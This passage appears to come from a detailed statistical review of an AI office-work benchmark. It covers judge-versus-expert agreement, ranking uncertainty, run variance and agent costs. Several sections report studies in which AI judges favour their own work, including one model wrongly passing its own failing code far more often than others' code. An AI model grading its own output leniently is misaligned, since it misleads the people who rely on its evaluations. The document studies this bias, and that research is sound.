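Grading everything in one session may also make the judge less accurate. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a paper on a system for evaluating AI applications in organizations, compared judge prompts on human-labeled examples. The judge did substantially worse when a single prompt covered several parts of a rubric, so the system uses a separate prompt for each part of a custom rubric. An MKA judge grades about 71 checks at once. The error rate from the human study should already reflect any loss of accuracy from this, if the judge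 graded full rubrics there too.

### The comparison with human experts

Singh and colleagues took 50 tasks from nine of the ten sectors, each with one deliverable from a leading model. Three experts in the field graded each deliverable independently, without knowing which model had produced it. For every check, they inspected the deliverable and the input files, marked pass or fail, and wrote down why. The AI judge graded each deliverable three times.

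The experts graded shortened versions of the rubrics. Singh and colleagues kept only the checks with a weight of 3 to 5. On tasks where the model had scored well, they also dropped some redundant checks that it had passed, to keep passes and fails balanced.

To measure agreement on a check, they paired each expert with each run of the judge and took the share of pairs with the same verdict. They then averaged the results over the tasks, with heavier checks counting for more within each task. Average agreement was 96.2% between the judge and the experts (95% confidence interval 94.7% to 97.6%) and 99.8% between pairs of experts.

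The experts' figure is very high. It corresponds to each expert disagreeing with the others on about one check in a thousand, in long documents where people would normally overlook a few things. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the checks being objective, with stated values and tolerances. Objective checks plausibly prevent most of the disagreements one would expect, but they don't explain why the experts made so few ordinary slips. Singh and colleagues don't mention any cleanup of the experts' verdicts before the calculation.

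Raw agreement can flatter a judge, since two graders who both pass most checks will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In the study, one side passed 69.1% of the checks by weight and the other 69.9%. Two graders giving random verdicts at those rates would both pass a check 48.3% of the time (0.691 × 0.699) and both fail it 9.3% of the time (0.309 × 0.301), so they would agree 57.6% of the time. Kappa is (0.962 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576) = 0.386 / 0.424, or 0.91. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so the judge achieves 91% of the possible improvement over chance.

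This compares well with other recent tests, although they measured somewhat different things. In *FinProBench* (2026), four AI judges from different developers graded professional financial documents from 20 tasks and agreed with one another on 89.5% of verdicts, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.76. In *EVIDENT* (2026), a test of whether agents that operate software through its screens base their answers on what they saw, an AI judge agreed with people on about 90% of the agents' runs. Its errors included accepting claims about photographs that the photographs didn't fully support, and rejecting a correct answer because it required the evidence to come from a particular page. MKA's rubrics probably prevent many errors of the second kind, because they specify what the answer should be, not how the agent should find it.

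The judge's total for each deliverable also closely followed the experts' total, with a correlation of 0.966, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge that gave every deliverable five points more than the experts did would have a correlation of 1. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) describes a real example, in which Anthropic's coding agent graded handwritten university exams. Its totals had a correlation of 0.97 with a human grader's, and two sessions a week apart gave nearly the same results, but in both sessions it was more generous than the human. It was also noticeably weaker on questions that required interpreting something visual.

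The human study left out checks with a weight of 1 or 2, which make up 48% of all the checks in MKA and 28% of the weight. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the 96.2% may not carry over to minor formatting checks. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), which tests how well AI judges assess charts, gives reason to expect lower accuracy on them. One judge overlooked overlapping text, another accepted a chart with missing data and visual clutter, and a third confirmed that a requested edit was there but missed unwanted changes elsewhere in the chart. Taking a majority vote over up to nine runs of the same judge helped some models moderately and others hardly at all, so running GPT-6 Luna several times might not solve the problem.

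The study also doesn't show whether the rubrics cover the faults that matter, because the experts graded against the same checks as the judge. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write research papers, tested this. Scientists read anonymized AI papers that continued their own work, and the developers measured the share of the scientists' criticisms that at least one rubric item addressed. Google DeepMind could do the same by asking experts to list a deliverable's faults before they see the rubric.

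### Which mistakes the judge makes

Taking the majority verdict of the three experts as correct, the judge was wrong on 3.8% of the checks. Singh and colleagues break this figure down, and the rest of the table follows from their numbers:

| | Experts say fail | Experts say pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge says pass | 2.4% (false pass) | 64.4% | 66.8% |
| Judge says fail | 31.8% | 1.4% (false fail) | 33.2% |
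| Total | 34.2% | 65.8% | 100% |

The judge wrongly passed 7.1% of the checks that the experts had failed and wrongly failed 2.1% of those they had passed. So it is more than three times as likely to pass a mistake as to fail something correct. The false-pass rate is a rough estimate, with a confidence interval from 3.6% to 11.4%.

Most false passes happened because the judge was too lenient with borderline answers. Suppose the second floor's area is 1,140 square meters, but the landlord's report gives 1,200 in the summary and mentions 1,140 as an alternative further down. An expert would fail the report for giving the wrong figure as its answer, but the judge might find the right one in the text and pass the report. The judge also passed deliverables that had the right content but lacked a required label.

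In some false fails, the judge made the opposite mistake and required the rubric's wording or structure where the experts accepted an equivalent. Others involved interactive files, where the judge read the code without running it. This matters most for the eight tasks whose main deliverable is a web page, since a button can work even if its code looks odd.

The judge does worse on failed checks, so its overall error rate rises as the work gets worse. Leading models fail almost half of the climb checks, the harder ones that make up the headline score, compared with about a third of the checks in the study. If the judge's error rates on passed and failed checks stayed the same, it would be wrong on about 4.4% of climb checks. Because the judge does better on passed checks, dropping some of them from the study probably didn't make it look more accurate, unless the dropped checks were unusually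 hard to grade.

### Does the judge favor OpenAI's models?

Singh and colleagues chose a judge from outside Google so that it wouldn't favor Gemini. They also see no sign that the judge favors OpenAI, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came last among the four models they tested.

That second argument doesn't work. If the judge had given Astra a two-point bonus, Astra's true Climb-WSR would be about 48% instead of the reported 50%, and Astra would rank last either way. Detecting a bonus requires comparing the judge's score with another grader's score for the same work.

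Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, made this comparison for medical answers. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. All eight models did this, and the two from OpenAI did it most, by 2.94 and 2.22 positions.

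The results for the weaker models are relevant to the argument about Astra. Qwen 3.5 122B came seventh of eight overall, and even as its own judge it ranked its answer above a competitor's only 30% of the time. Yet it placed its answers 0.73 positions higher than the other judges did. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers, as MKA's judge prompt does, doesn't prevent this bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the bias became slightly smaller.

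However, their study is about ranking, while MKA's judge marks one deliverable at a time. When the same models gave scores from 0 to 5, the pattern was much less clear. One of the OpenAI models scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, possibly because it was strict with everyone. Ansari and colleagues also had no completed review by doctors to show which judges were right.

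Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied pass-or-fail checks like MKA's. They had 12 models grade one another's work. A program could establish the correct verdict for two of the kinds of task: following simple instructions, such as writing without commas, and writing computer code that had to pass a set of tests. On the code, GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time, about as often as those of MKA's judge. But when code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from an unrelated model. High overall accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a strong bias in the few errors a judge makes. The evidence was weaker on the simple instructions, where only two of the 12 models showed a statistically significant bias.

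Their third test used HealthBench, OpenAI's health test, which has more subjective checks. No program could settle the verdicts, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five AI judges as the standard. GPT-5 inflated its own score by about four points out of 100, relative to how it scored the other models. It was 1.54 times as likely to wrongly pass its own work as that of unrelated models. Several other judges showed no such bias or the reverse, and GPT-5 didn't favor OpenAI's smaller open model, gpt-oss-120B.

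If GPT-6 Luna had the same tendency in MKA, its false-pass rate for OpenAI's work would be 10.9% instead of 7.1%. An OpenAI model that fails half of the climb checks would gain about 1.9 points. These figures are only illustrative, because HealthBench has many checks on tone and communication, where Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference than in checks on accuracy.

There is also good evidence that an AI judge doesn't necessarily favor its own answers. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, an earlier model in the same line as MKA's judge, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Both models answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and graded all the answers, each at three effort settings. The Luna judges gave Luna's answers an average of 87.4% and Sonnet's 88.6%. The Sonnet judges gave them 86.1% and 86.4%. The Luna judges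 were therefore more generous than the Sonnet judges by 1.3 points on Luna's answers and by 2.2 points on Sonnet's. If Luna favored itself, the difference should have been larger on Luna's answers.

Lin also found that removing the rubric's detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. When the official answer was removed too, the judges agreed much less and scores rose by seven points out of 100. This supports MKA's design, since its checks state the expected values. Lin's study also supports using a cheap judge at medium effort, because more expensive judges and higher effort settings barely changed the scores. But the answers in the study were only a few hundred characters long, drawings came as written descriptions, and no human graded any of the answers. A judge of MKA deliverables has to find the relevant number in a long file and look at the pages,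 which gives it more opportunity to grade too generously.

Self-preference in MKA is therefore probably smaller than in the medical studies, at least on factual checks. The conflict is most direct for GPT-6 Luna, which is both the judge and a ranked model, so it grades its own work. Artificial Analysis also reports that all four OpenAI models are among the best choices for their cost, and that claim could be affected if the judge favored them by even a point or two.

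A straightforward test would be to have a second judge from another company grade the existing deliverables, which would need no new agent runs. If OpenAI's models lost ground to other companies' models under both a Claude judge and a Gemini judge, that would point to favoritism by Luna. *ChartAnno* (2026), a test of adding annotations to charts, used GPT-5.4 as both its main judge and one of the models tested. It also used a group of judges, and leaving GPT-5.4 out of that group didn't change the order of the five models. Pombal and colleagues found that a vote among several judges reduces self-preference without removing it, so a mixed panel would also be an improvement for regular use.

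Singh and colleagues could begin to measure self-preference with the data they have. A judge may rate its own work highly because that work is better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) recommends measuring self-preference as the difference between a judge's scores for its own work and a trusted set of reference scores. The verdicts of MKA's experts could serve as the reference, and Singh and colleagues would only have to report the judge's errors separately for each developer. With 50 deliverables in total, however, they could detect only a large bias.

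### Could the errors reorder models two points apart?

The judge's errors could change the models' ranking if it is more lenient toward one model than another, but almost certainly not if its error rates are the same for every model.

Suppose first that the error rates from the human study apply equally to two models. One truly passes 52% of the climb checks and the other 50%. The judge wrongly fails 2.1% of each model's true passes and wrongly passes 7.1% of its true failures, so it reports 54.3% and 52.5%. Both scores are more than two points too high, and the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.8, but the order stays the same.

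The judge's random mistakes also add a little noise. With 200 tasks, an average of 39 climb checks per task and independent errors, they would typically move the gap between two models by about a third of a point. The noise would be larger if errors were clustered, for instance because the judge failed to open a file properly. In an extreme case, where one bad reading flips every verdict of the same kind in a task, the typical shift would be about a point and a half.

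A bigger concern is that the judge may be more lenient with some models than with others. Claude Fable 5.2 is 2.2 points ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, and both fail a little under half of the climb checks. A difference of about five percentage points in their false-pass rates, such as 9.5% for Fable and 4.5% for Carbon, would be enough to create that gap. The human study couldn't rule this out. Even its interval for the average false-pass rate is almost eight points wide, and each model contributed only about a dozen of the 50 deliverables if they were split equally among the four models.

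A judge from a third company may still treat Google and Anthropic differently. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 overrated Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 2.0 points and underrated Google's Gemma 3 27B by 2.6, relative to how it treated all the models on average. Gemma is a small open model, and GPT-5 also underrated some other small models, so it may simply have been harsher on weak answers than the other judges were. Fable and Carbon are much closer in quality, so such a large difference between them is less likely.

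## Which models did best, and how certain is the ranking?

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest published MKA score, about 57%, but Gemini 4 Carbon's score is so close that the benchmark's 200 tasks can't show which model is better. The evidence that both beat GPT-6 Astra is fairly strong. A newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, reached 56% on 18 November 2026, which is also close to the top score.

### The four models in the technical report

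Singh and colleagues give three scores for each of the four models they tested, in percent:

| Model | Climb-WSR | Overall WSR | Regression-WSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 56.56 ± 3.63 | 73.26 ± 2.45 | 95.71 ± 1.68 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.34 ± 3.24 | 71.89 ± 2.15 | 96.36 ± 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.01 ± 3.54 | 70.98 ± 2.46 | 95.81 ± 1.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.24 ± 3.25 | 69.34 ± 2.10 | 95.17 ± 1.07 |

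The number after each ± sign gives a 95% confidence interval. Fable's Climb-WSR, for instance, has an interval from 52.9% to 60.2%. Roughly, its average would plausibly lie in that range if it did a very large number of tasks like these 200.

The order is the same on Climb-WSR and Overall WSR. On Regression-WSR, which covers the checks that the earlier panel reliably passed, all four models score above 95%, and the differences are small compared with the intervals. Fable's interval is almost twice as wide as Carbon's, which suggests that Fable had a few very bad results among many near-perfect ones. Two tasks with a score of zero, the score for a refusal, would explain this. Singh and colleagues don't say whether that happened.

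The Climb-WSR intervals are wide because the tasks differ so much. The widths of the intervals imply that each model's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 23 to 26 points, so a model that averages 55% will often score below 30% or above 80% on a single task.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

The gap between two models' scores on each task is more informative than whether their intervals overlap. Carbon's interval runs from 51.1% to 57.6% and Astra's from 47.0% to 53.5%, and this overlap makes the difference between them look more uncertain than it is. Both models did the same tasks, so a hard task lowers both scores without showing which model is better.

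Here is an invented example with five tasks:

| Task | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 75 | +5 |
| 2 | 30 | 28 | +2 |
| 3 | 60 | 61 | −1 |
| 4 | 45 | 40 | +5 |
| 5 | 70 | 66 | +4 |
| Average | 57 | 54 | +3 |

Model A's scores vary by 50 points across the five tasks, but the gaps between the two models all lie between −1 and +5. Five tasks are very few, but the gaps favor Model A much more clearly than the two columns of scores do.

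A paired bootstrap turns such a list of gaps into a confidence interval. A computer draws five tasks at random from the original five, putting each one back before the next draw, so some tasks can come up more than once and others not at all. It might draw tasks 1, 3, 3, 4 and 5, whose gaps average 2.4. It repeats this thousands of times, then drops the lowest and highest 2.5% of the averages. The remaining range is the 95% interval. If it includes zero, the results don't establish which model is better. The method is called paired because each time the computer draws a task, it takes both models' scores on it.

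Singh and colleagues did this with the 200 real tasks and published three comparisons. The last column below is an estimate that follows from their intervals if the resampled averages form a bell curve:

| Comparison on Climb-WSR | Gap in points | 95% interval | Resamples in which the first model leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable over Carbon | +2.22 | −0.94 to +5.49 | about 91% |
| Carbon over Opus | +1.33 | −1.70 to +4.41 | about 80% |
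| Carbon over Astra | +4.10 | +1.00 to +7.11 | more than 99% |

Only the third interval excludes zero, so Carbon's lead over Astra is statistically significant. Singh and colleagues report that Fable's larger lead over Astra is too. The other two gaps are small enough to be due to chance in which tasks the experts wrote. Fable is still more likely than not the better model on this kind of work, and its true lead over Carbon could be as large as five points.

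Singh and colleagues call the top three models statistically indistinguishable, but they give no interval for Fable against Opus, the pair with the largest gap, at 3.55 points. The published intervals for the other pairs extend a little over three points on either side of the gap. If Fable's and Opus's scores are about as correlated across tasks as those of the other pairs, their interval would extend about 3.3 points on either side and just exclude zero. Fable's lead over Opus is therefore probably statistically significant by the usual standard. Google DeepMind could check this in minutes with the scores it already has.

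Astra came last of the four, 2.77 points behind Opus. A similar estimate for this gap gives an interval that just includes zero, so the results don't clearly separate the two models.

Comparing four models means testing six pairs, which raises the chance that at least one lead looks significant by luck. A simple correction is to divide the significance threshold for each pair by six. Carbon's lead over Astra is then almost exactly on the borderline. Fable's lead over Astra should still pass comfortably, but its probable lead over Opus would not.

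If Fable's true lead over Carbon is 2.2 points, a benchmark would need about 420 tasks of this kind to have a 50% chance of detecting it, and about 860 to have an 80% chance. MKA is big enough to detect gaps of about five points between leading models, but the scores at the top of the leaderboard are closer than that.

### Each model ran only once

Singh and colleagues ran each model once on each task, and the judge graded each deliverable once. They list this as a limitation and say that the intervals reflect the choice of tasks but not variation between runs or gradings.

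The bootstrap intervals already account for luck that varies independently from task to task. If a model has a lucky run on one task and an unlucky one on the next, its task scores become more scattered, which widens its interval. The intervals don't account for anything that affected all of a model's runs together, such as a fault in its developer's service that week or a judge that is consistently lenient toward its style.

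Each model ran each task only once, so MKA's published results aren't enough to tell how much of the difference between two models on a task is luck. Fable and Carbon are only 2.2 points apart on average, but the interval for that gap implies a standard deviation of about 23 points on a single task, so one of the two did far better than the other on many tasks. If those differences would recur in repeated runs, a firm should find out which model suits its own kind of work, but if they are mostly luck, it might do better to run one model twice and pick the better result.

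Luck may affect the scores. In the experiment where Carbon worked without the image viewer, two of its runs on the same engineering task scored 86.2% and 78.7% on Overall WSR. This is weak evidence because it comes from one task under unusual conditions. But if a model's Climb-WSR on a task typically varies by ten points from run to run, luck alone would typically put the measured gap between two models off by about one point over 200 tasks. Carbon's 1.3-point lead over Opus could easily disappear if both models repeated the test.

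Artificial Analysis handles this differently in VIALS-AA, its test on scientific images. Every model attempts each of the 161 tasks three times, and the main score counts only the tasks it gets right all three times. Carbon got 103 tasks right all three times, and GPT-6 Astra got 101. The company found that models that solve similar numbers of tasks at least once can differ a lot in how consistently they solve them. MKA's score, an average over single runs, doesn't measure this consistency.

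However, single runs are common for long office tasks. According to its list of methods, Artificial Analysis runs each task once in AA-Briefcase, GDPval-AA and Harvey LAB-AA, which all ask agents for finished files, and three to five times in many tests with shorter answers. Cost is an obvious reason, since a second set of MKA runs with Fable would cost about $7,000 at list prices.

Google DeepMind ran each panel model three times, so it already has some of the missing data. The differences among those runs would show how much a score varies by chance, at least for the earlier models.

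### Leaders by sector and file type

The launch leaderboard has the same top three as the technical report. On 10 November 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 57%, Carbon 54% and Opus 53%. The two Claude models ran at their "max" effort setting and Carbon at "high", its top setting. Artificial Analysis also wrote that costs vary nearly thirtyfold among models within ten points of the top score, with GPT-6.1 Sol the cheapest. Sol must therefore have scored at least about 47%, despite the disadvantage of being on the panel that defined the climb checks.

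No model leads in all ten sectors. Fable is first in software and data, engineering, logistics and mapping, and business, and it shares first place in finance with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Opus leads in education and construction, and Sonnet leads narrowly in law and government. Google's models lead in the other two sectors, Gemini 4 Argon in science and Carbon in healthcare.

Each of these results is based on only 20 tasks. The width of a confidence interval depends on the square root of the number of tasks, so going from 200 tasks to 20 makes it wider by a factor of

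$$\sqrt{\frac{200}{20}} = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$$

The average margin of error in the technical report is about 3.4 points, but it grows to roughly 11 points for a single sector of 20 tasks. A model that scores 55% in healthcare could plausibly have a true average between 44% and 66% on such tasks. The margin for the gap between two models also grows within a sector, from about 3.1 points to about 10. These estimates assume that tasks within a sector vary as much as tasks in general. If the tasks within a sector were more alike, the margins would be somewhat smaller.

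Within a sector, a lead of less than about ten points over a rival therefore means little. Sonnet's narrow lead in law and government is effectively a tie.

The lack of an overall winner is also weak evidence that the models have different strengths. Suppose Fable were better than Carbon by 2.2 points in every sector. With 20 tasks per sector, Carbon would still score higher in about a third of the sectors, and Fable would have less than a 2% chance of beating it in all ten. With ten other models also competing, we should expect several different sector leaders even if one model were truly the best in every sector.

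Claude models lead or share the lead in eight of the ten sectors, so the pattern seems clearer when results are grouped by developer. But Anthropic has four models on the launch leaderboard and Google has two, so Anthropic had more chances to come first by luck. OpenAI also has four models but leads in none of the sectors, which fits Astra's lower score in the technical report.

Artificial Analysis also ranked the models by the type of file they had to produce. The table adds the number of tasks with each main deliverable, from the technical report, and the approximate gap at which two models would be clearly different:

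| Output | Leader on Climb-WSR | Tasks | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Fable | 45 | 7 points |
| Word document | Fable | 42 | 7 points |
| Slide deck | Fable and Opus | 34 | 8 points |
| Spreadsheet | Fable, narrowly | 32 | 8 points |
| Text | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30 | 8 points |
| Image | Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | 9 | 15 points |

The image result is based on nine tasks, so it is weak evidence that Google's models are better at producing maps and diagrams. DeepSeek's first place in text is the most surprising result, because text is the only category not led by an Anthropic or Google model. Only six of the 30 text deliverables are plain-text files, and if Artificial Analysis counted only those, two models would need to be about 18 points apart to be ranked reliably.

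The company found that results vary less by file type than by sector. That may be partly because most file types have more tasks than a sector does, so luck affects their averages less.

Word documents and text files were the hardest outputs, and no model scored above 52% on either. For Fable, this implies an average of at least 59% on the other 128 tasks, if the text category includes all 30 text deliverables. That is at least seven points higher, but luck in the choice of tasks could produce a gap of about that size. All the models did the same Word tasks, so their low scores together add little independent evidence that Word documents are harder.

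Even if the difference is real, the file format may not be the cause. The Word tasks include legal and regulatory reviews and feasibility studies, which could be hard in any format. To separate the effect of the format from the difficulty of the work, Google DeepMind would have to ask for the same work as a Word document and as a PDF.

### Do the report and the leaderboard use the same runs?

The sources don't establish whether Singh and colleagues and Artificial Analysis are reporting the same runs. Getting nearly the same scores would confirm the results only if the runs were separate.

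Some details suggest separate runs. Singh and colleagues write that Artificial Analysis hosts and grades the benchmark "independently", and Artificial Analysis says that it runs every task itself. The MKA entry in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes the evaluation as the company's own "implementation" of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis also lists a tool for fetching web pages that isn't among the four tools in the technical report, although the search tool may cover it.

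The costs also differ. Fable's average cost per task is $35.28 in the report and $31.97 on the leaderboard, while Carbon's is $5.63 and $6.29. This is weaker evidence of different runs than it seems, because the discount for input that a developer's systems have recently processed may have been counted differently. For its main index, Artificial Analysis uses its own measurements of how often each model gets that discount. If it did the same for MKA, the same runs could look cheaper for one model and more expensive for another.

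The report's scores for Fable, Carbon and Opus round to 57, 54 and 53, the same as on the leaderboard. If task scores typically varied by ten points between runs, a fresh set of runs would match all three only about one time in twenty. If they varied by five points, it would happen about one time in five. So either the leaderboard uses the same runs as the report or the averages are quite stable. Until Google DeepMind or Artificial Analysis says which, the leaderboard shouldn't count as a replication of the report.

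### Scores since the launch

Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that Gemini 4 Neon reached a Climb-WSR of 56%, two points better than Carbon and "on par with" Fable. The comparison with Fable is fair. But Neon's two-point lead over Carbon is no larger than Fable's, which was not significant. Neon may well be a better model than Carbon, but MKA alone doesn't establish it.

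The effort setting can change a model's score considerably. On GDP.pdf, the test on long professional documents, Neon scored 33.4% at high effort but only 28.0% at the more expensive "xhigh" setting. A difference of that size on MKA would be enough to move a model from first to third among the four in the technical report. An MKA score therefore applies only to the setting used, and the article doesn't give the setting for Neon's 56%.

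Artificial Analysis' launch article of 17 November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), gives no MKA scores for OpenAI's newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. The same gain on MKA would take it to about 55%, level with the leaders, but gains on one test often don't carry over to another. On Artificial Analysis' index for coding agents, GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than its predecessor, and GPT-6.2 Sol lost three points.

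## How do the agents work, and why do their costs differ so much?

The agents work in a loop of turns, and their costs differ mainly because some take far more turns than others. Each turn resends the run's history to the model, so the cost rises steeply as a run gets longer. Claude Fable 5.2 averages 129 turns and $35.28 per task, while Gemini 4 Carbon averages 47 turns and $5.63 for work of about the same quality. Token prices also vary between models, and several prices changed within a month of the launch.

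### A run in Stirrup

Artificial Analysis released its harness, Stirrup, in December 2025. According to Artificial Analysis' *Stirrup* (2025), the company studied agents such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and built the harness to let the model decide how to approach a job. Stirrup doesn't impose a fixed order of work, such as reading every file before writing anything.

For each MKA task, Stirrup starts a fresh Linux container with four virtual processors and up to 16 GB of memory. The input files are in one folder, and the container already has most of the software an agent is likely to need, including LibreOffice, which opens and converts office documents, and Tesseract, which turns printed words in an image into text (optical character recognition, or OCR). Singh and colleagues list four tools: view_image, finish, web_search and code_exec, which runs shell commands and Python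 scripts for up to five minutes per command.

The view_image tool accepts image files such as PNG and JPEG, but not PDFs or slides, so the agent has to convert the landlord's floor plans first. A plan on A1 paper (about 84 by 59 centimeters) has roughly 17 million pixels at 150 dots per inch. By default, Stirrup's code shrinks images to about one million pixels before sending them, according to Artificial Analysis' documentation page *Agent*. That would reduce a room label 20 pixels high to about five, which is too small to read. Singh and colleagues write that view_image keeps an image's native resolution, so MKA apparently doesn't use this default. An agent can also avoid the problem by cropping. On one engineering task, Carbon called view_image 23 times on different parts of a single mechanical drawing.

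When the agent calls finish, it lists the files it is submitting. The harness checks that each file exists, so it can detect a misspelled filename but not a blank page.

The extra web-fetch tool in Artificial Analysis's launch article may be part of the same setup, since the JavaScript edition of Stirrup combines search and fetching in one component. The difference hardly matters, because the container has internet access and an agent can download a page with code.

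Four limits apply to every run:

| Limit | Value | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 250 | The harness warns the agent during the last 20 turns, then stops the run |
| Time | 8 hours | The harness stops the run |
| Context | Up to 1 million tokens | Models with a smaller maximum get less |
| Compaction | At 70% of the context | The harness replaces the history with a summary |

Compaction keeps a long run going, but the model loses any details that the summary leaves out. The files are still in the container, so the agent can use extra turns to look at a floor plan again. Compaction starts when the context is 70% full, which is 700,000 tokens for a model with a context of a million tokens and 140,000 for one with a context of 200,000.

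The time limit is generous, since even Fable averages only 83 minutes. The turn limit is tighter, because Fable averages more than half of the 250 turns allowed. Some of its runs may well hit the limit, although Singh and colleagues give no count. Artificial Analysis allows 500 turns in AA-Briefcase, another test of office work.

### Tokens, time and money

Singh and colleagues give these averages per task:

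| Model | Input tokens | Output tokens | All tokens | Turns | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 40.10M | 378,900 | 40.48M | 128.8 | 83.2 | $35.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.75M | 208,800 | 19.96M | 91.4 | 33.8 | $10.29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 6.92M | 129,500 | 7.05M | 46.6 | 29.2 | $5.63 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.39M | 42,000 | 2.43M | 29.0 | 18.5 | $6.03 |

Nearly all the tokens are input, although an average MKA task has only about seven files. Most of the input is repeated, because a model keeps no memory between requests and the harness has to resend the whole conversation each time, including earlier tool results and images. The cost of a session therefore grows with the square of its length, as Oz points out in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*.

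The arithmetic is simple. If every turn adds *a* tokens to the history, the first turn sends *a* tokens, the second sends 2*a*, and so on. Over *n* turns, the total is

$$a + 2a + \dots + na = \frac{a\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

Doubling the number of turns makes the total about four times as large. With *a* set to 5,000, a value chosen to fit the data, the formula comes close to the real figures for all four models:

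| Model | Turns | Input from the formula | Actual input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 128.8 | 41.8M | 40.1M |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.4 | 21.1M | 19.8M |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 46.6 | 5.5M | 6.9M |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.0 | 2.2M | 2.4M |

The formula also works for an individual task. On a construction task with road photographs, Carbon averaged 43 turns and 4.87 million input tokens, close to the formula's 4.73 million. The close fit is partly luck, because the formula ignores compaction and assumes that all of a model's runs are equally long. But it suggests that the four models add similar amounts of material per turn, and that Fable processes 17 times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra mainly because it takes more than four times as many turns.

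It is less clear what Fable does with the extra turns. About three quarters of its output is reasoning, text that the model writes for itself before it acts, compared with about three fifths of Carbon's. Fable may be checking its work more thoroughly or taking smaller steps, but the averages don't show which.

An agent's total time depends on how long each turn lasts as well as on the number of turns. Opus takes almost twice as many turns as Carbon but only 16% more time, because its turns average about 22 seconds, compared with 38 or 39 seconds for the other three models.

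### How caching keeps the bill down

Developers charge much less for input that their servers have recently processed. In prompt caching, the server stores its work on the start of a conversation and reuses it if the next request begins in exactly the same way. An agent's history mostly grows at the end, so it suits caching well. In the four models' MKA runs, between 93.7% and 97.7% of the input came from the cache.

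That range is about what the formula predicts. If only the latest addition to the history is new at each turn, the repeated share of all input in a run of *n* turns is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), or 93% for 29 turns and 98% for 129.

Carbon's $5.63 is possible to reconstruct from its token counts. The standard prices in Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* are $4 per million input tokens, $0.20 per million cached input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Singh and colleagues don't give Carbon's own cached share, so the calculation below assumes 93.7%, the bottom of their range:

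| Part of the bill | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 0.436M | $4.00 | $1.74 |
| Cached input | 6.484M | $0.20 | $1.30 |
| Output | 0.130M | $20.00 | $2.59 |
| Total | 7.05M | | $5.63 |

The result matches the published figure to the cent, which makes the assumption plausible. Without caching, the same run would have cost about $30. One output token from Carbon costs as much as 100 cached input tokens, so output accounts for 46% of the cost but less than 2% of the tokens. The total number of tokens is therefore a poor predictor of cost.

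The cost is also sensitive to the cached share. Carbon's average would drop to about $4.60 if the share were 97.7% and rise to about $6.30 if it were 91%, close to the $6.29 on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Fable's cost would fall to the leaderboard's $31.97 if its cached share were about one percentage point higher.

### More tokens or higher prices?

GPT-6 Astra uses about a third of Carbon's tokens but costs slightly more because its prices are much higher. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a million tokens cost $10 for new input ($12.50 if the server stores it for reuse), $1 for cached input and $50 for output. These prices give the $6.03 in the table if about 94% of the input was cached. GPT-6 Astra's average task would cost less than $2 at Carbon's prices, while Carbon's would cost about $18 at GPT-6 Astra's prices.

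OpenAI also doubles its input price and raises its output price by half when a request has more than 272,000 input tokens. GPT-6 Astra's requests average about 82,000, so the surcharge probably rarely applies to them. An agent that worked like Fable, whose requests average more than 300,000, would incur it on much of every run.

Fable costs more than Carbon both because its runs are longer and because its token prices are higher. *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices per million tokens of $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cached input. At Carbon's prices, Fable's tokens would cost roughly $21 per task. The longer runs thus raise the cost from Carbon's $5.63 to about $21, and the higher prices raise it to $35.28. Fable would cost far more if Anthropic's discount on cached input weren't so large. The discount is 97.5%, compared with 95% for Google's Carbon and 90% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

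### The Pareto frontier

GPT-6.1 Sol costs $1.11 per task on the leaderboard. One Fable run costs about as much as five runs of Carbon or 29 of Sol.

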